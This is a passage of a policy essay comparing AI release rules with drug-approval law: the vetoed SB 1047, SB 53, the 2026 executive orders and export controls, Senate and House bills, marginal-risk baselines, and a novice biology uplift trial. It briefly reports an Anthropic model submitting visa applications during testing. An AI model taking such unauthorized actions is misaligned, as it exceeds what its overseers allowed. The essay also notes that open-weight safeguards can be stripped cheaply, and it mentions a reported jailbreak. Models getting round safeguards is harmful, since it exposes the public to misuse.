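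The standard developers had to meet also became weaker. Until August 2024 the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that, under the bill's text, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so opponents were wrong to say that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. A group of Caltech researchers called such a guarantee virtually impossible.

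Wiener nevertheless changed the wording to "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, Calvin explains that this is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, whereas an assurance is a claim about the model itself. If a developer runs every test that a sensible company would run and the results are inconclusive, it cannot give an assurance that the model is safe, but a court might well find that it took reasonable care.

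In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz told worried readers that under the new standard of reasonable care "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". Brookings expected the standard to be less rigorous but to give more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. Developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill now mostly spelled out what that duty meant for frontier models.

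The August amendments also removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and allowed the Attorney General to sue only when a critical harm had happened or was imminent, rather than for careless practices before then. Anthropic, another frontier developer, had asked for the limit on lawsuits. This limit brought the bill closer to the 1906 drug law, under which the government could act only after a bad product was on sale.

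Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### What legislators passed instead

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 sets no level of safety that a model must reach, so a developer can comply by following an undemanding plan.

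New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments modelled on SB 53, which has no such ban.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal outlined a licensing scheme in 2023 that made a licence conditional on testing before release. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part, or without handing over the information the department requested, would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill came closer to drug law than any state measure, but it set no standard for passing the tests. Congress had not acted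 on it by the end of 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut this and has the burden of proof, but the outcome decides only which duties apply, not whether the model may go on sale. A developer of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

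In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | What the developer must do | Who judges the risk | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer, or a court if the state sues | The developer can release the model |
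| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report on new models | The developer | The developer can release the model |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Follow a safety protocol and hold back a model with unreasonable risk | The developer, or a court if the state sues | The developer can release the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Join a federal testing programme and hand over information | The department tests, but the bill sets no pass mark | The developer can release the model if it has cooperated |
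| EU AI Act, for systemic-risk models | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | The developer, with the Commission able to step in | The developer can release the model |

### Too little evidence to restrict open weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. The department's telecommunications agency, which had earlier considered the 510(k) route, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to gather evidence on the risks, evaluate it and prepare to act if necessary.

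A new drug stays off the market when an FDA reviewer finds too little evidence to judge it, but the Commerce Department's similar finding left developers free to publish their models' weights. The burden of proof remained with those who wanted limits. They were badly placed to meet it because the developers knew most about the models and had no duty to test them.

There were good reasons for this default. Open-weight models let researchers examine how a model works and let small companies build products without paying a large developer. A restriction would have immediately reduced these benefits to prevent harms that nobody had yet demonstrated.

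Waiting for evidence of danger before restricting AI models makes most sense when a mistake can be reversed. A developer can switch off a dangerous model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model that others have downloaded. An open-weight model's safeguards may not last long either. According to Brookings, in 2024 a determined person could remove them from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If government monitoring revealed a serious danger in an open-weight model, the government could restrict later models, but people would already have copies of that one.

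## Government review of AI models in 2026

In April 2026, two years after the Commerce Department found too little evidence to restrict open-weight models, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of partner companies, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Officials and businesses feared that attackers with such a model would find flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

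No federal law required Anthropic to test for this, publish the results or hold the model back. The company produced the evidence, judged it and set the limits itself. A competitor with the same results could legally have released its model to everyone.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

The government had a small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had founded inside the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. In early May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It could already test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI had about 30 staff and had carried out 40 evaluations. It had received $30 million since 2024, less than similar centres in Canada and Singapore. Developers did not need a good result from CAISI to release a model.

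On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration might issue an executive order on models that could create security vulnerabilities. He said developers would release them only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this would apply the 1962 rule to AI, keeping a model off the market until its developer had met the burden of proof.

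The testing Hassett described was less like what drug law requires. He said the government and private companies were together testing Mythos "left and right" to make sure it did no harm to American businesses or the government. A drug's sponsor has to run its own trials and only has to show that the drug's benefits outweigh its harms.

David Sacks, a technology investor, had left his post as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He objected on the same network, saying that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months regardless of what American companies did, so the government should strengthen the defenses of American systems instead of constraining American developers.

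He was right that an American approval rule would not bind a Chinese developer. But fixing software takes time, and defenders need to know which flaws a new model can find before attackers do. That is a reason to give defenders early access to the strongest models, even if those models don't need approval.

### An order withdrawn and an order signed

The White House's draft order was much weaker than Hassett's remark suggested. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked version that would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, if the developers agreed. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Developers would not have had to prove anything, and officials who found a danger would have had no new power to stop the release.

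President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks each spoke to him that morning or the evening before, and Trump then called off the signing. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. That description fit poorly because the reviews were voluntary, but Sacks had told a senior official that he worried they might one day become mandatory.

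Trump signed a narrower order on June 2. It set up a process with four steps, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, lay out:

- Within 60 days, several agencies create a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
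- The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
- The developer then releases it first to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.

One clause bars reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks pushed for this wording, as did Hassett's own deputy, Ryan Baasch, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Sacks also got the testing window cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary, although others in the talks wanted it compulsory.

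The June order was less strict than even the 1938 drug law, which gave officials 60 days to review a drug. Under the order, officials had 30 days, could review a model only if its developer agreed, and could not reject it. Levi and colleagues expected, however, that a company that declined might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or getting early access to other developers' models.

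The scheme could still reduce harm without any proof of safety. A delay can make a hacking model less dangerous, though it does not make a drug safer. If the model can find 1,000 flaws in common software, and the trusted partners use it to fix 900 of them before the wider release, attackers who get the model later have only 100 left to exploit. This works for flaws that someone can fix, but it would do little about a model that helped people make a biological weapon.

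### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The June order gave the government no power to stop a release, but officials soon turned to export controls. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a critical account for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) writes that when Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Claude Fable, the administration used those controls to bar foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

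Fable was off the market for weeks. It returned by mid-July, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House, with new safeguards that passed users' requests to a weaker model more often. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

Anthropic said it had tested its models with government officials beforehand and received assurances that they were safe. The government then acted on verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that another company had reported, and published no expert evaluation. The models stayed offline until Anthropic had satisfied officials, and nobody outside the talks knew what that required. In practice, the developer had the burden of proof and its models were off the market by default, only weeks after Trump had signed an order ruling out any such requirement.

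The emergency power in the 1962 drug law also lets the government act at once, but the company gets a hearing afterwards, whereas Anthropic got a negotiation with the government.

Londoño thinks that FDA-style approval would be a bad way to govern AI and that the administration's improvised version was worse. An agency that works under a statute has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and Congress can oversee it. In the Fable case, the government did not make its reasons public, and there was no obvious way to contest them.

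This is a strong argument about procedure, and it supports his request that Congress set clear limits on what officials can do, but it doesn't show that the officials were wrong about the danger. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown prevented serious attacks or only deprived Anthropic's customers of a few weeks' use. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who supports more regulation, was also uncomfortable with the method. His office described the Commerce Department as having to "awkwardly use an export law" to deal with the models' hacking abilities. Lieu's bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, which is a narrower duty than showing that the systems are safe.

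### A secret framework

In August the White House finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House had still not made the framework public.

Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed hacking test could teach people how to hack. But a developer needs to know what it has to show, and the public needs some idea of what a model had to do to pass. Drug companies and courts could read the FDA's 1970 regulation on adequate studies, whereas outsiders cannot check a decision against a classified threshold.

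Görgen had raised this problem in May, when the leaked draft gave the testing to the NSA. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court. An intelligence agency works in secret to protect the country, and it might even have an interest in a model's hacking abilities. Görgen concludes that being examined by the NSA does not count as passing a safety review, which seems right if officials publish neither the standard nor the result.

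### The Senate's duty of care

In July, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

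Under the July bill, a developer's duties would have depended on its size. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish reports and disclose incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have needed a published safety framework and an independent audit every year. The bill included an emergency power for the government and would have overridden some state laws, but it would mainly have required developers to show what they were doing, not to get approval.

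In September, the Senate discussed going further. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several heads of large AI companies had called for slower development.

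The draft's text was not public, so outsiders know of it from Senate aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on September 11 that the draft would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products.

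The burden of proof would therefore have shifted during the process. A developer would have had to produce evidence of reasonable care only if the secretary asked for it, and could otherwise have released the model. To stop a release, the government would have had to act first, but under these terms it would not have needed a judge's permission beforehand, because the company would have had to go to court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have, however, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

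They also seem not to have settled who would have to persuade the judge, and whether the judge would defer to officials' findings, as in drug cases, or decide independently, as in supplement cases.

Suppose officials thought there was a 40 percent chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the government had to show that this would probably happen, it would lose, because 40 percent is less than even odds. If it only had to show that the risk was unreasonable, as it did with ephedra, it could win on the same evidence. Its case would be easiest if the court asked only whether officials had some reasonable basis for their finding.

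The senators also disagreed about who should do the testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could enable cyberattacks or help make nuclear or biological weapons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

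Trump said on September 14 that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor that the talks had stalled. Cruz said the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January, and that he was frustrated by this (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December the debate had shifted to other bills.

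### What campaigners and companies asked for

On September 16, while the senators were still talking, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, several AI safety groups, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the letter (ARI 2026). They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory safety standards, and they wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further.

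The letter called for binding standards but not for premarket approval. It left open whether developers would have to show a regulator, before release, that their models met those standards. It gave a good reason for compulsory audits: under the voluntary agreements, outsiders could see only as much as the companies allowed.

Others did want approval. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called in October for an FDA-style system.

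In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. In December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to make sure people "remain in control of the future".

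A burden of proof applies to one product at a time, so a developer that could prove each model safe could move as fast as it liked. A limit on pace would apply to the whole industry and hold back safe models along with dangerous ones. Companies might prefer an agreed slowdown because no competitor could then gain by ignoring it. Some may also sincerely doubt that anyone yet knows how to prove a model safe.

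### The White House accord

On September 29, the day Cruz and Klobuchar admitted that their talks had stalled, Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

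The accord sets no penalties, and developers still decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may understate the pressure on the companies. Anthropic had lost the use of two models that summer when the government used a power nobody had expected it to use, and a company that broke its promises to the president might fear similar action.

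On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI, using his preferred name for the technology. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told developers to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

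In early December, officials met the six companies again and set dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had to hire external auditors by December 31, with standards for their controls and reviews by their boards due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are ready.

The auditors will be outsiders, like the independent drug testers that *The Denver Post* wanted in 1962, but the companies will hire them directly. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and under a voluntary accord no regulator can reject the auditor's report.

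The government's own testers may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. When Upjohn appealed to the FDA's superiors about Panalba, the agency had at least published its finding. If the AI testers send their findings only to the White House, companies with friends there might get dangerous models through review while others struggle to clear safe ones.

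### A lawsuit and a British proposal

On November 12, Public Citizen, which had signed the September letter, and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

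As plaintiffs, the groups bear the burden of proof, as the government did under the 1906 drug law, but they lack the government's power to inspect. Company leaders' public warnings may help them, since a company would find it awkward to tell a judge that a danger is fanciful after its chief executive has publicly called it real. But a general warning is weak evidence about any particular model.

On November 30, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Burnham indicated that international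 principles should come before a British law on AI, so for now the proposal would not require developers to prove anything to a British regulator.

### Three bills in December

In early December, members of Congress published two bills that went further than anything the Senate negotiators had discussed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them with a revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan was now promoting without Obernolte's formal support. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

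Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the 1962 drug law. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current practice. That fairly describes what happened to Fable, though the administration's reviews are still officially voluntary.

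The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would address the lack of oversight before release that Anderljung and colleagues had worried about in 2023. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

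The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

| | Who tests the model | Who decides on release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer | The developer can release it |
| Senate draft, as reported in September | The developer, with government auditors able to test | The developer, unless the government blocks it | The developer can release it |
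| White House accord | The developer and the auditors it hires | The developer | The developer can release it |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks it | The developer can release it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer, if the model meets federal standards and the secretary does not block it | The developer can apparently release it if it meets the standards |
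| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator | The model stays off the market |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, even though the MONITOR Act has the stricter default. The two bills protect against different failures. If the regulator were short of staff, the MONITOR Act would hold every model back, while the SAFE AI Act might let a dangerous one through. If the regulator had enough staff but depended on what companies chose to show it, evaluators inside the companies would probably learn more than outside organisations. Drug law partly avoids this choice because the FDA can inspect a company's records and must approve the drug.

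Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only 18 months after passage, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most measures would begin in the middle of 2028. The bill was published only eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Congress is unlikely to act that quickly. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Democrats will then be in the majority, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The House passed the 1962 drug law unanimously, whereas in early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican supporter and the other two bills had none.

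## What an AI developer would have to prove, and with what evidence

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, someone would have to decide what a developer must show to get a model approved. The claim "this model is safe" is too vague to test. Drug law requires "substantial evidence" of the specific effect claimed on a drug's label. An AI developer would need an equally specific claim, stating which uses it covers, which harms it rules out and what the model is compared with.

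### Safe for which uses, against which harms

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The company has to be confident that the agent won't put something harmful into the code. It would help if the model's developer supplied a safety argument for the model that the robot maker could build on, but frontier developers do not currently provide one.

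Such an argument would be hard to write, because the developer doesn't know what its customers will do with the model. A coding mistake that annoys someone playing a game could injure someone standing next to a robot. A developer making claims about the model alone can therefore show little about harms that depend on how a customer uses it. The developer can show more about harms that depend mainly on the model's abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

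Google has tried to define a harm of this kind. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a Google model crosses the company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition covers the people, the harm and the comparison, but the paper still rates Google's thresholds as too vague. Nobody can test for "severe" harm without knowing how many deaths count as severe.

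*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets a more exact standard. Its hypothetical developer has to show that the expected harm from misuse stays below a threshold, T. The developer considers novices with less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. If T were one expected death a year, a model that created a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack killing 10,000 people would reach the threshold.

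A claim like that is useful because a developer can fail to meet it. But it covers only novices, so a model might pass and still give trained scientists a great deal of help.

### Marginal risk: compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds beyond what people could do without it. Someone who wants to make a weapon, for example, can already use textbooks, search engines and older AI models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In their method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, the analyst first specifies a threat, then assesses the existing risk and how well current defences work against it. The analyst then estimates how much risk the model adds and how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions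 behind the estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open weights for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without that measurement, the side with the burden of proof loses, and in 2024 that side was the people who wanted to restrict open weights.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what was already available.

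The choice of comparison can also determine the answer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four possibilities: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose that 5 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 8 percent with a developer's previous model, and 9 percent with either its new model or a competitor's. The new model raises the success rate by four percentage points over the internet alone, by one point over the previous model, and not at all over the competitor's model.

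A regulator that compared each model only with the one before could approve a series of small increases in risk. If it allowed one extra percentage point each time, ten models could raise the success rate from 5 to 15 percent without any of them failing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which comparison they use. The 510(k) route for medical devices has the same weakness. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries instead judge a system against acceptance criteria set in advance.

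Williams and colleagues found at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose safety policies referred to competitors' models. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

This makes some sense, since a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But a company may not be able to tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can hurt more people even if it is no worse than the first. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport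 regulators also compare systems, but they require a new one to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no real baseline for comparison, because the danger doesn't exist without the AI. In these cases, a developer would have to show that the whole risk was acceptable.

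A regulator could reasonably compare a model against two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the world before modern AI, shows whether the total risk has become intolerable. A baseline of what is available today shows how much good refusing this particular model would do. Developers should not be able to switch between the baselines or change the consequences of failing. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety policies, records that one developer changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The developer disclosed the change, but a drug's sponsor could not have made such a change.

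### What could efficacy mean?

A regulator would also need to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. A general-purpose model has no stated use by which to judge those benefits, and each substitute for a stated use has problems.

The developer could name some uses, such as programming, and show that the model helps with them. People would then use it for other purposes too, much as doctors prescribe drugs off-label, but without an expert deciding whether each use is appropriate.

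A developer could also offer scores on general benchmarks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) collects several objections to these. One is that professional exams test what language models do best, which is not what lawyers spend their day doing. A high score is some evidence that a model is useful, but it doesn't show how much a law firm's clients would benefit.

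Sales are a third possible form of evidence, since hundreds of millions of people would not keep using a product that did nothing for them. They are probably better evidence for a chatbot than they were for Panalba, because a user can often see whether an answer worked. They are weaker evidence where users can't check, as with medical advice, and they don't measure harm to people who don't use the product.

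It would make more sense to require proof of efficacy only when there is a serious risk to weigh against the benefits. A developer that can show its model adds almost nothing to any grave danger shouldn't also have to prove that the model is useful for ordinary tasks such as homework. If the model does add to a danger, the developer should have to show the benefit of the dangerous ability itself. For example, expert help with laboratory work might be very useful to biologists but of little use to anyone else. The developer could then offer it only to biologists and lose few of the benefits.

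### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But good written answers may not help someone with no laboratory experience. An uplift trial tests whether they do by comparing how well people perform a task with and without a model's help.

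*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in four-hour sessions on five basic tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. The participants had the equipment and a list of supplies, some irrelevant, but no instructions.

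The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the ordinary internet, but AI tools were blocked. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main question in advance.

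That question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Other results leaned towards the AI group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, with its largest lead at 69 percent to 55 percent. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

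Some participants may have used the models badly. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem from one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers could check this.

By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This study is better evidence about whether a novice could plan the work, but Hong and colleagues' trial deserves more weight on whether a novice could carry it out, because a laboratory is closer to the real danger.

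### The same nine successes under two burdens

If a regulator could block a model only by proving that it makes novices more successful, the models in this trial would stay on the market. The trial provides very little evidence for blocking them, since slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

Now suppose the developer has to prove that its models raise novices' success rate by no more than five points. The trial's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, about 17 percent would succeed with it at the top of the interval, a rise of more than ten points. The developer hasn't ruled that out, so the models stay off the market.

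Both decisions follow correctly from the same nine successes. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and the much lower rate left them with few successes to compare. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

But the trial did rule out a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI, which lies well outside its interval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial result of that size with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A developer that only had to disprove a fivefold effect could have relied on this trial, at least for models of mid-2025 and people like these participants. So a law would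 need to say how large an increase the developer has to rule out, as well as who has the burden.

Anthropic had already taken on something like this burden voluntarily. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model was dangerous, but it added safeguards against weapons misuse because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Opus 4 was among the models available in the trial, and the result doesn't undermine the precaution, because the trial couldn't confidently rule out a substantial effect either.

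### How large a trial would have to be

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many people a developer would need. Suppose a share p of novices succeed without AI, the model in fact makes no difference, and the developer wants to rule out a rise of δ:

n per group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

The 1.96 sets a 2.5 percent limit on the chance of clearing a model that adds δ. The 1.28 gives a harmless model a 90 percent chance of passing. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.095/0.0025, or about 400 people in each group. The formula is only approximate here because it assumes that the number of successes follows a bell curve, and each group would have only about 20 successes.

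| Rise to rule out, from 5 percent | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 |
| 5 points | 400 |
| 2 points | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 10,000 |

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because they were looking for a much bigger effect, a rise from 19 to 40 percent. By this formula, a trial of that size could reliably rule out only a rise of about 11 points or more.

Their trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. At the same cost per person, a trial with 800 participants would cost about $10 million. A developer that spends $100 million or more on training a model could afford that, but could hardly afford the 20,000 participants needed to rule out a single point.

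Time is a bigger problem. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way. A company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The METR author therefore suggests using quicker tests for each release and running large trials about twice a year to check whether those tests are reliable. He limits this suggestion to releases that a developer can reverse. If approval were compulsory, the developer would have to wait for the trial, as drug companies do, and by then competitors might have surpassed its model.

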